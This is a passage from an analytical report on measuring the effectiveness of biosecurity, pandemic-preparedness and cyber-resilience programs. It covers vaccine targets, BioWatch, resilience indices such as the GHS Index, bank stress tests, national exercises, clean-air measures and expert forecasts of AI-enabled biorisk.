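Recent outbreaks have tested part of the process. Rwanda began a trial of a vaccine against Marburg virus nine days after declaring an outbreak in September 2024. In early 2025, Uganda began a trial of a vaccine against a type of Ebola four days after declaring an outbreak. Both countries could move fast because scientists had already developed candidate vaccines and made doses. The outbreaks ended too soon for the trials to show how well the vaccines worked.

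A new virus from an unfamiliar family would be much harder. Treatments are another weakness. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the mission, has warned in its yearly reviews that treatments lag behind vaccines.

The target also covers only the time until a product is ready. A year after the first COVID-19 vaccines became available, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Governments could meet the 100-day target in the next pandemic and still leave most people in those countries unprotected for a year.

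### Two clear targets that disappointed

BioWatch began in 2003 as a defense against one threat, the release of a dangerous germ into a city's air. DHS put air samplers in more than 30 metropolitan areas. Staff collected the filters and took them to laboratories, so detecting an attack could take up to 36 hours. In theory, doctors would still have time to treat people before they fell ill.

When GAO reviewed the program in 2015, the system had raised 149 alarms from 2003 through 2014, about one a month, and none came from an attack. The laboratories had detected genetic material from naturally occurring organisms. More seriously, DHS lacked reliable information about whether the system could detect the attacks it was meant for, because DHS had never set performance requirements based on those attacks. DHS had canceled a faster version in 2014, after GAO reported that it could cost $5.8 billion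 over its lifetime.

BioWatch's staff could easily count samplers and filters. They could also have tested the system against a defined attack, for example by releasing a set amount of a harmless germ at a set distance. DHS tested parts of the system, but without a defined attack to compare the results with, it couldn't tell whether the system was good enough.

The US smallpox vaccination campaign had an even clearer target. In December 2002, as war with Iraq approached, the government announced plans to vaccinate about 500,000 civilian health workers, then up to 10 million emergency workers. In *Adverse Events Associated With Smallpox Vaccination in the United States*, Casey, Iskander and colleagues (2005) counted 38,885 civilian vaccinations by the end of October 2003, about 8 percent of the first goal. They also counted 100 reports of serious illness after vaccination, including 21 cases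 of heart inflammation and three deaths, though the vaccine didn't necessarily cause them all.

Many health workers doubted that an attack was likely, and some worried about side effects and who would pay if they became ill. The armed forces, which could order people to take the vaccine, gave it to more than 450,000 by mid-2003. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence that Iraq had the smallpox virus.

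The military campaign reached its target and the civilian campaign missed by a wide margin, but the attack they had prepared for never came. The decision to vaccinate may still have been right, since insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns down. But the number of people vaccinated is a poor measure of the risk removed. A government also needs an estimate of p, the probability of an attack, which officials probably overestimated here.

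The investment in vaccines had some value anyway. The US had also funded a safer smallpox vaccine, which health workers used in 2022 against mpox, a related disease. A specific program can therefore help against a threat its planners didn't have in mind, but only if that threat happens to resemble the one they planned for.

### When attackers change route

Unlike smallpox during a vaccination campaign, terrorists and criminals look for another way to attack when one is blocked. Enders and Sandler (1993) found in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* that after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. An evaluator who counted only hijackings would have overestimated the benefit.

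If a defense blocks B attacks, a share s of those attackers switch to another route, and each switched attack does a fraction r as much expected harm as before, then:

net attacks prevented = B × (1 − s × r)

For example, if better patching blocks 100 break-ins, 70 percent of the criminals try stolen passwords instead, and those attempts do half as much harm on average, the net benefit equals preventing 65 break-ins. If every criminal switches and does just as much harm, the net benefit is zero. In both cases, the program's staff can accurately report 100 blocked break-ins.

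High coverage can also mean little because attackers can switch targets. If 90 of a region's 100 hospitals install a defense and criminals concentrate on the other ten, the defense may remove far less than 90 percent of the risk. Funders could partly correct for this by giving more weight to the hospitals that attackers are most likely to choose, but they would have to update the weights as attackers adapt.

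The argument has limits because some routes are much harder than others, and an attacker who has to switch may give up or make a mistake that leads to arrest. If nearly every path to an engineered pandemic requires synthetic DNA, as IFP argues, blocking that step will prevent more harm than closing one of many ways into a computer network.

### How far the contrast holds

| | Threat-specific program | General program |
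|---|---|---|
| Unit of success | Orders caught, flaws patched, days to a vaccine | Hours to restore a service; often only money spent or plans written |
| Baseline | Usually available, such as 326 days for a COVID-19 vaccine | Available for a listed function, but not for unlisted threats |
| End date | Planners can set one, though upkeep continues | Rare |
| Outside test | Trial orders, planted flaws | Drills for losing a known function |
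| Ease of gaming | Moderate: staff can choose a flattering denominator or count easy cases | High: staff can also relabel spending or redefine success |
| Value if the threat forecast is wrong | Often low, with exceptions such as the smallpox vaccine | Potentially high, but hard to measure |

Real programs aren't always purely threat-specific or purely general. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for AI safety research, lists both DNA screening and faster patching under "societal resilience". Patching is specific to computer security but, like keeping offline backups, fairly general within it. A general fund that pays for such projects can report each project's milestones, as long as it doesn't present them as proof that the whole fund works.

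The milestones of threat-specific programs mostly prove that the programs produced their planned outputs. DARPA's competition also showed that AI systems can find and patch most flaws planted in code, and updated screening software has passed a similar test in the laboratory. None of the programs has measured a fall in the total risk of cyberattacks or pandemics.

The clearest advantage of threat-specific programs is that their failures show up sooner. Anyone could see within a few months that the civilian smallpox campaign had stalled, because officials had announced a target and reported progress against it. DHS had no comparable target for its general preparedness grants, so even after years of spending it was unclear whether they had succeeded or failed.

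## Scoring the resilience of countries and companies

A general program rarely has one result to count, so some researchers score a whole country or company instead. A resilience index combines several indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for things nobody can observe directly. A funder can treat a rise in a country's score after a general program as a sign of success only if the index has construct validity, meaning evidence that the score tracks real resilience. The best evidence would be that countries or companies with high scores suffer less when a shock hits.

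### How researchers build an index

Researchers define resilience, choose indicators for it, put the indicators on a common scale, and then weight and combine them. Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters*, describe several American examples. One is the Baseline Resilience Index for Communities, which has the same initials as FEMA's BRIC grant program but no connection to it. Its creators chose 36 metrics in five categories: social, economic, institutional, infrastructure and community. They rescaled each metric so that the lowest county gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

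scaled value = (county's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

They then averaged the metrics within each category and added up the five averages, so a county can score from 0 to 5.

A ranking can depend on how its components are weighted. Suppose country A scores 90 out of 100 for data backups and 30 for cybersecurity staffing, while country B scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, A leads by 60 to 55. If staffing makes up 60 percent of the total, B leads by 56 to 54.

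Averaging also lets a strength hide a weakness. A country with perfect response plans (100) but nobody able to carry them out (0) averages 50. Multiplying the two scores and taking the square root would instead give 0, which is more sensible when each part is useless without the other.

The rescaling also means that if every county improves by the same amount, no county's score changes. An index like this can show which counties are ahead, but not whether all of them are safer than they were ten years ago.

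### An index for AI risks

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, adapted this approach to AI. They sort indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm. Coping capacity covers the resources for responding and recovering right after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce a risk or prepare for it over the medium to long term. These are some of their suggested indicators:

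| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; share of businesses with cyber incidents | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality; presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response teams; number of cybersecurity professionals; how widely users install patches | Emergency plans; stockpiles of medical countermeasures; training for first responders |
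| Adaptive capacity | Training of future security staff; standards for critical infrastructure; AI tools for cyber defense | Screening of synthetic DNA orders; sharing of information about threats; AI-based disease monitoring |

Gandhi and colleagues also considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society made no meaningful response. That definition would have been closer to the counterfactual an evaluator needs, but they judged it too hard to measure.

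Some of the indicators are rough substitutes. For example, the suggested measure of cybersecurity professionals is the number of developers a country has on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Australia ranks 19th in the world with 1.8 million, but few developers work in cybersecurity.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data, but did not attempt a total score. Their main difficulty was the lack of a baseline, because they had not defined how much resilience would be enough or collected comparable data for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, so they often learned how Australia compared with other countries but not whether it was well protected.

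In the trial, Australia ranked well in several areas despite real weaknesses. It scored 50 out of 100 for its oversight of research that people could misuse and ranked second in the world, even though it doesn't require suppliers to screen synthetic DNA orders. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15 percent of Australian government bodies met required security practices in 2024. Australia also ranked fifth for its health system, but it has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

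Even without a total score, the exercise showed that Australia could build up medical stockpiles, introduce DNA screening, train more responders for chemical and biological attacks, and get more government bodies to follow basic security rules. A total would have made these gaps harder to see, because the top-tier cybersecurity rating would have partly canceled out the 15 percent.

### Scoring a company from its own documents

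Simons and colleagues worry that "resilience" could become a buzzword. They adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. They chose 16 indicators, drawing mainly on recommendations from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Four concern vulnerability, such as how much a company lets its agents do without human approval. Four concern coping capacity, such as whether the company keeps logs of what its agents did. Eight concern adaptive capacity, such as whether outside organizations try to provoke harmful behavior from deployed agents.

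As a case study, they searched 21 Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, read the matching passages, and assigned 142 excerpts to the indicators. Coverage was strongest where resilience matched Microsoft's product strategy, such as verifying each agent's identity, testing agents' capabilities, and selling security tools. It was weaker where a commitment could conflict with commercial interests, such as fixed limits on risk, emergency shutdowns, compensation for people harmed, and disclosure of incidents. This pattern is plausible, but it comes from one company, and the documents include blog posts about Microsoft's security products, which would discuss what Microsoft sells.

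The number of excerpts was a poor measure of how much Microsoft had committed to. Risk thresholds had the most excerpts, at 25, but Microsoft promises only further review and safeguards for a model that crosses its "critical" threshold, not that it will withhold the model. Error remediation had 15, mostly about repairing computer systems, with little about helping people harmed by an agent. Simons and colleagues noticed this because they read the passages. Counting matches alone would have given Microsoft a high score on both topics.

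Interpreting the passages requires judgment, though. Simons and colleagues report that the documents did not discuss rapid intervention, yet their evidence includes Microsoft software that checks agents' actions as they happen and stops risky ones. They have not yet tested whether independent readers would sort the passages the same way.

The method mainly measures disclosure. A company can get credit for a published shutdown procedure that its staff ignore, and none for an excellent one it hasn't published. It could also improve its profile by posting an old policy online. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify whether Microsoft does what it describes. They also leave open whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe incidents, and suggest checking this against incident databases. Until someone does this, the scores haven't been shown to measure resilience.

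### How a preparedness index did against COVID-19

Researchers have run this kind of check on the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, from which Gandhi and colleagues took much of their biological data. The index appeared in October 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. It uses public information to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on prevention, detection, response, health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which covers political, social and economic conditions.

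The early results looked bad. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The positive correlation means that countries that had scored as better prepared tended to report more deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) notes that the index failed most of the published tests.

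One innocent explanation is that countries with good laboratories detect and report more of their deaths. Another is that rich countries have more old people, who were far more likely to die of COVID-19. The result also depended on the date of the comparison, so an evaluator could have reported failure or success for the same index by choosing a different month. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation across the UK and major European Union countries of 0.52 early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021.

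Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both under-reporting and age in 183 countries. They replaced reported deaths with excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number. They then compared each country with the United States:

mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ (US COVID-19 death rate at each age × people of that age in the country)

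A ratio of 2 means that a country had twice as many excess deaths as it would have had if its people had died at the US rate for their age. The correlation between GHS scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it, so better-prepared countries tended to do better. When Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for income per person, each additional 5 points on the index was associated with a ratio about 0.21 lower.

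This result depends on whose estimate of excess deaths is right. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research center in Seattle. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. In countries with low GHS scores, the institute's figures were generally two to three times as high as the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two sources rely too much on reported deaths, and they cite research in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as officials had reported. They may be right, but many of these countries lack reliable death records, so all three sources fill the gaps with statistical models. Several of the study's researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

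*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* separates the effects of the two corrections. Over the first 300 days of each country's outbreak, a 10 percent higher GHS score was associated with 3 percent more reported deaths. Correcting for incomplete data changed this to 7 percent fewer deaths, and also adjusting for age changed it to 10 percent fewer. Only the last figure is close to statistically significant.

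Most of the apparent paradox in the early studies came from comparing countries that have older populations and count their deaths with countries that have younger populations and often don't count them. The early studies therefore don't show that preparedness was useless, but the later studies provide only moderate evidence that the index predicts how many people die.

Ledesma and colleagues also argue that the index was an inventory of plans and resources and was never intended as a forecast. The commentary *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* questions whether comparing scores with outcomes can prove preparedness measures invalid. By contrast, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an international review of the pandemic, wanted a fundamental rethink of how governments measure preparedness. Treating the index as an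 inventory is reasonable when a health ministry uses it to find out what it lacks, but doesn't help a funder who wants to treat a higher score as lower risk, because that use requires a forecast.

### Do indices mostly track wealth?

Rich countries have more laboratories and hospital equipment, but they also have many other advantages in a crisis. An index could therefore predict losses well but give a funder little information beyond how rich a country is.

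Suppose the correlation between resilience scores and low losses is 0.5, and that both have a correlation of 0.7 with wealth. Statisticians can calculate how much of the relationship remains among equally wealthy countries:

remaining correlation = (0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.02

Almost nothing is left, so a funder who paid one of these countries to raise its score without making it richer would have little reason to expect lower losses.

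Something like this may have happened with the GHS Index. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Advanced economies scored 57.9 on average and emerging economies scored 47.4. Across all 59 countries, those with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The relationship was weaker within each group, and in most years it was not statistically significant. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index works better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar economies.

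Their evidence is also limited, because splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect and the sample leans toward richer countries. In a much larger sample, Ledesma and colleagues did find a relationship after adjusting for income, though they had to rely on modeled deaths for many poor countries.

Adjusting for wealth can also go too far. If rich countries survive pandemics better because they buy good disease surveillance, then comparing only equally rich countries hides some of the benefit of surveillance. But a comparison across countries can't easily separate the effect of surveillance from the effects of everything else rich countries buy.

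Some components of the index track mortality much more closely than others. In the data from Ledesma and colleagues, age-adjusted mortality had a correlation of −0.60 with government effectiveness, −0.27 with emergency planning, −0.12 with practicing response plans and −0.03 with emergency response operations. The last two are too weak to distinguish from zero. Practice may still be useful, because the index records only public information about it. Government effectiveness was the strongest predictor, but a preparedness grant is less likely to change it than the other components.

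The United States had the highest GHS score in the world, yet 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study had lower mortality ratios. The country had the equipment and the plans but used them badly. Ledesma and colleagues point to states that followed different strategies, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages from officials.

An AI index could easily have the same weakness. The vulnerability indicators in the framework from Gandhi and colleagues include income per person, tax revenue as a share of the economy, and the impartiality of public services. These may well affect how a country copes with an AI-assisted attack. But if researchers find that high-scoring countries suffer less, they will need to check whether the AI-related indicators improve on a forecast based on income alone.

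### Tests within one country

Places within one country share a central government and often keep similar records, so comparing them removes many national differences. In *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, Boyce (2023) tested two American indices across all 50 states and Washington, DC, in three periods of 2020. In the first period, better-prepared states had higher reported death rates on both indices. In the second, higher scores on one index were associated with lower excess mortality. Boyce found no other significant relationships. An index that can distinguish between very different countries may not be much use for distinguishing between similar states.

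Natural disasters allow a larger test because they happen often. Bakkensen and colleagues compared five indices with the harm from disasters in ten southeastern US states from 2000 to 2012. Their data included more than 67,000 records of an event hitting a county, with over $170 billion in property losses and 3,394 deaths. For losses, they adjusted for how much property was at risk, how severe the event was and how often disasters hit the county. They then checked whether greater resilience or lower vulnerability on each index went with less harm.

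| Index | Property losses | Deaths | Federal disaster declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Resilience Index for Communities | Wrong direction | No clear link | Wrong direction |
| Community Disaster Resilience Index | Right direction | Right direction | No clear link |
| Resilience Capacity Index | Right direction | Right direction | No clear link |
| Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI) | Right direction | No clear link | Right direction |
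| Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) | Right direction | Right direction | Wrong direction |

Four out of five is a decent result for property losses. Disaster declarations are the least reliable test, because politics influences them. But a county planner could not have predicted these results from how carefully each index was built. The Baseline index is one of the most widely cited, and its metrics come from a detailed review of theory and statistics. In counties that both cover, its scores correlate at 0.8 with those of the Community index, yet higher scores went with lower losses on one index and higher losses on the other. This may be partly because they cover different areas, since the Community index includes only counties on or near the Gulf Coast.

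Models using the indices also explained only 4 to 10 percent of the variation in losses, even with the adjustments for property, severity and past disasters. All three outcomes mainly reflect the initial damage, so the test provides little evidence about recovery. Bakkensen and colleagues recommend using indices to decide where to look more closely, not to direct investment in particular communities.

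Household surveys come closer to what an evaluator would want. Smith and Frankenberger (2018), in *Does Resilience Capacity Reduce the Negative Impact of Shocks*, used data from before and after severe 2014 floods in northern Bangladesh to study whether households' capacity to absorb a shock, adapt to it and make lasting changes helped them keep getting enough food. Households with more of this capacity coped better.

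This design has two strengths that the COVID-19 studies lack: it compares many households in the same flood, and it measures food, which is closely related to what the index was supposed to protect. It still doesn't show that raising a household's score would have protected that household, since families with more capacity may also have had better land or more helpful relatives. Other things were changing as well. Under a large aid program in the area, SHOUHARDO II, the number of months a year that households had enough food had already risen from 5.9 in 2010 to 11.1, and people also received food and money after the flood.

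Researchers could use the same design for AI risks by scoring the resilience of several hundred hospitals now and recording how long each one loses access to patient records in later cyberattacks. Attacks on hospitals are common enough to make this feasible within a few years, but it would reveal little about new kinds of attack.

### What a funder can do with a score

A funder can find gaps by looking at an index's separate indicators, as Gandhi and colleagues did for Australia. It can also track change over time if the index keeps the same indicators and weights and uses a fixed scale. "15 percent of government bodies meet the security rules" is a better baseline than "Australia is in the top tier", because the percentage can rise whether or not other countries improve.

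Crediting a grant with reducing risk is much harder. The average mortality ratio in the study by Ledesma and colleagues was 1.79, so a difference of 0.21 is about 12 percent. But a health ministry that used a grant to raise its GHS score by 5 points can't cite the study as evidence that it cut deaths in the next pandemic by 12 percent. The study compared countries that differed in many ways besides their scores, and did not follow countries as their scores rose. The ministry might also have gained some of its points by publishing plans it already had.

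A funder needs a comparison group to credit a grant with even the change in an indicator. Suppose a grant pays for security work at 50 government bodies, and the share that meet the rules rises from 16 to 40 percent in three years. If the share rises from 16 to 34 percent among 50 similar bodies without the grant, most of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The grant then accounts for about 6 percentage points, or three government bodies. To estimate how much the grant reduced losses, the funder would also need to know how much less damage attackers do to bodies that follow the rules.

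## Testing performance with drills, staged failures and forecasts

Resilience indices mostly record what a country or company has. An evaluator can instead observe what happens when something breaks, in a real incident or a staged test. This evidence suits general programs because staff can measure how much a service degrades and how quickly it recovers without knowing what will cause the next failure.

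### The resilience curve

The standard measure comes from earthquake engineering. Under a framework that Bruneau and colleagues proposed in 2003, an analyst plots Q(t), the percentage of normal function that a system delivers at time t. Q drops when a shock hits and climbs back to 100 as people make repairs. The loss is the area between the curve and the 100 percent line, from the start of the disruption to full recovery:

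loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt

Suppose ransomware cuts a hospital network to 40 percent of its normal work, and the network recovers evenly over 10 days. Plotted over time, the lost work forms a triangle 60 points deep and 10 days long, with an area of ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percent-days. This is the same loss as closing completely for three days. The network then invests in backups and spare equipment. In the next attack, it falls only to 70 percent and recovers evenly over four days, losing ½ × 30 × 4 = 60 percent-days, which is 80 percent less than in the first attack.

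The curve also separates two kinds of improvement, a smaller drop and a faster recovery, which Bruneau and Reinhorn call robustness and rapidity. The network would have lost 150 percent-days with only the smaller drop and 120 with only the faster recovery.

This calculation doesn't depend on the ransomware, since staff could count completed operations, scans and appointments in the same way after a flood. Bruneau and Reinhorn wanted engineers to be able to use the framework for both natural and human-made disasters.

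An evaluator still has to compare losses from similar attacks. If the second attack was weaker, the network would have lost less even without the investment. A staged test avoids this problem because the organizers can wipe the same copy of the records system before and after the investment and time how long staff take to restore it.

Someone also has to decide what counts as function. A hospital running at 40 percent of normal function could be treating every emergency and postponing everything else, or it could be turning ambulances away. The curve starts only when something has failed, so it omits the benefit of preventing attacks through better security. Bruneau and Reinhorn treat a lower chance of failure as a separate part of resilience.

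### Limits on disruption at UK banks

Adding up losses over time can also hide a short but dangerous drop in service. The hospital network would lose the same 60 percent-days if it shut down completely for a little over 14 hours, which could be far worse for emergency patients than four days of reduced service. UK financial regulators deal with this by setting a limit on each disruption.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and insurers. Its *Operational resilience* explains the rules that require each firm to list the services whose failure could endanger the firm or the financial system, and to set an "impact tolerance" for each. This is the maximum tolerable disruption, and it always includes a length of time. If a firm judges that five days without a service would put UK financial stability at risk, its tolerance for that service must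 be no longer than five days.

When firms set these limits, they must assume that a disruption will happen and ignore its cause, its probability and how often it might recur. This is close to what a general program needs. But firms must then show that they can stay within the limits in "severe but plausible" scenarios, and whoever writes those scenarios has to consider causes again.

Firms had until March 31, 2025, to finish this work. A year later the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects customers and markets, reviewed their annual self-assessments. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) reports good progress, including investment in backups that nobody can alter and in standby data centers, but also that many firms would struggle to stay within their tolerances after a severe cyberattack or a major supplier outage. An evaluator who looked only at spending would have seen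 the new backups and missed this gap. The gap may be wider than reported, because the firms assessed themselves.

The Bank of England also runs tests across several firms at once. In its 2022 test, an imaginary attacker with help from an insider changed the payment details at two firms to redirect customers' money. Until then, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had expected firms to make every payment on the day it was due. In *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*, Breeden and Mackinnon (2023) explain that hurrying to meet this deadline could do more harm than missing it, and that some firms couldn't restore their services until a supplier had recovered. The committee revised its expectation to allow for both situations.

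That was a sensible change, since a bank that restarts with corrupted data could send money to the wrong people. It also means a firm could miss the deadline and fall under one of the new exceptions, so anyone tracking results over time would need to note which version of the limit applied.

The 2024 test concerned the settlement of trades between financial institutions. *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025) reports that most participants lacked a mature understanding of the committee's tolerance. Firms that disconnected from a hacked system might also exceed both their own limits and the committee's while waiting for outside assurance that it was safe to reconnect. Some participants refused to process urgent transactions first because they thought the FCA's fairness rules prohibited it, a misunderstanding that a list of each firm's backups would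 not have revealed. The FCA then clarified that prioritizing payments to protect financial stability was unlikely to break those rules.

Both tests were voluntary, and participants modeled or discussed their responses instead of dealing with a real failure. The regulators have a more realistic program, CBEST, in which testers imitate real attackers. They work in firms' live systems, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *2024 CBEST thematic findings* (2024). Live tests show whether a defense works when it is tested, but testers can't risk stopping the country's payments to see how banks would cope.

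AI is also changing which scenarios are severe enough for a stress test. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reported that members of Parliament called for AI-specific stress tests in January 2026. That July Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, told them that frontier AI "raises the bar" for a severe but plausible scenario. He said future tests would probably put more weight on attacks that hit many firms at once. He also said the Bank was considering whether to expect more of some critical systems, such as the ability to rebuild from scratch in an isolated environment.

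The tests are slow compared with the growth of AI capabilities. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a test based on a cloud provider outage that began in April 2026, with findings due in summer 2027. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, the length would grow about ninefold in the roughly 15 months between the start of the test and its findings.

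### Whether anyone acts on an exercise

National exercises test how ministries, hospitals and local officials work together, which no organization can test alone. An exercise reduces risk only if people fix the problems it reveals.

In 2016 the UK government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a flu pandemic. In *Lloyd*, an article in a local-government magazine, Peters quotes the final report's conclusion that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The official inquiry into COVID-19 later heard that the government had kept the lessons secret from local authorities. By June 2020, the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations. Cygnus worked well as a test but mostly failed to reduce risk, and a funder who only counted exercises would have missed that failure.

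The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* recommends that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and, within six months, a plan that specifies who will take each step. The government said it would aim to publish reports within three months but might need up to 12 for its largest exercises, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

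Its next big exercise, Pegasus, shows how long this can take. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025) records that participants responded to an invented virus from a fictional island on three days in September and October 2025. The government planned a further phase on recovery for summer 2026 and the full report for winter. It used early findings in its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, so officials could make changes before the full report.

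About 6,000 professionals took part in each of the first three phases, but that impressive number measures only effort. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026), Baroness Finn pointed out that a few separate days can't reproduce the exhaustion of a real pandemic. Lord Scriven said that local emergency planning groups now understood their roles better but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained. If those people leave, the next exercise may reveal the same faults.

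The best evidence would come from retesting the faults found in an earlier exercise. Suppose an exercise reveals 20 faults and officials report a year later that they have fixed 16. Organizers then repeat the relevant parts without warning and find that only 10 are fixed. The result to report is 10 out of 20, and the gap between 16 and 10 indicates how reliable the official list is. The UK has promised to run one major exercise a year and publish the findings each time, so it could do this cheaply by retesting old faults in new exercises.

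### Clean air against unknown germs

Inspectors can measure some physical defenses, such as air filters and far-UVC lamps, without staging an emergency or knowing which germ to expect. Far-UVC lamps emit short-wavelength ultraviolet light that damages microbes but barely penetrates human skin. Supporters like these defenses partly because they work even if nobody has noticed an outbreak, whereas vaccines and masks depend on someone detecting it first.

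Engineers measure a room's supply of clean air in air changes per hour, the number of times an hour the room receives its own volume of clean air. If a 200-cubic-meter classroom has two air changes per hour, filters that clean 800 cubic meters an hour add the equivalent of four more, for a total of six. If an infected student breathes out virus at a steady rate, and the virus leaves the air only through ventilation and filtering, its concentration settles at a third of what it would be without the filters. Inspectors can check the filters by releasing harmless particles and timing how fast they disappear.

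Far-UVC has done very well on this measure in the laboratory. Eadie and colleagues (2022) sprayed bacteria into a room-sized chamber with three air changes per hour. With five lamps running, the level of live bacteria fell by 98.4 percent, as much as it would with another 184 air changes per hour.

Even when the inspector measures the same air quality, the number of infections the filters prevent depends on the germ. In a common model, the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−d), where d is the dose a person inhales, in units that reflect how infectious the germ is. Suppose a virus would infect half of the students in the classroom without the filters. The filters cut the dose to a third, which lowers that share to 21 percent and prevents more than half of the infections. A virus ten times as infectious would infect 99.9 percent of the students without the filters and 90 percent with them.

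Real buildings add further complications. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. They found no statistically significant drop in respiratory infections on their main measure, although a secondary analysis suggested a modest reduction. The lamps' effect may have been limited because residents also catch infections in rooms without them.

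A funder should therefore measure coverage as well as clean air. The share of their time together indoors that people spend in rooms meeting a clean-air standard would be a more useful measure than the number of devices, since a school may switch off a noisy filter. An hour in a quiet library would still count the same as an hour in a crowded bar, though one infected person can reach far more people in the bar.

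These measurements are still stronger evidence than most general programs have, though clean air does not stop germs that spread through food or water.

### Forecasts with and without safeguards

Nobody can stage a catastrophic epidemic to test a safeguard, so some researchers ask experts to estimate how much the safeguard would reduce the risk. They ask for conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely an event is if a stated condition holds. Experts make the same forecast with and without the safeguard, which gives a direct estimate of how the risk would differ without it.

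Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people. They then asked how the answer would change if AI reached certain abilities or governments and companies adopted certain safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, gives these median answers from the experts:

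| Condition | Yearly probability of the epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

In the flu scenario, the safeguards would cut the probability by 0.85 percentage points, or about two-thirds. For an epidemic that killed exactly 100,000 people, this would save an average of 850 lives a year. Few other methods produce an estimate of risk reduction, but this one covers the whole package of safeguards, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

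These forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. Most thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

In a later study, a different group of forecasters made the opposite mistake and overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would finish all three tasks. Only 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent of the other group. Virologists were the furthest off, with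 a median forecast of 40 percent.

Forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the trial's result lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a major outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. That is a reasonable response to new evidence, but it shows how imprecise the method is. One trial moved the median by a third, and in the first survey the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. If a broad program cut the risk from 0.3 to 0.294 percent, no panel could detect the change. The trial used AI models from summer 2025, so the lower estimate may already be out of date.

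Conditional forecasts of rare disasters are also nearly impossible to score. Only one of the two conditions will come true, and checking even that forecast would take centuries.

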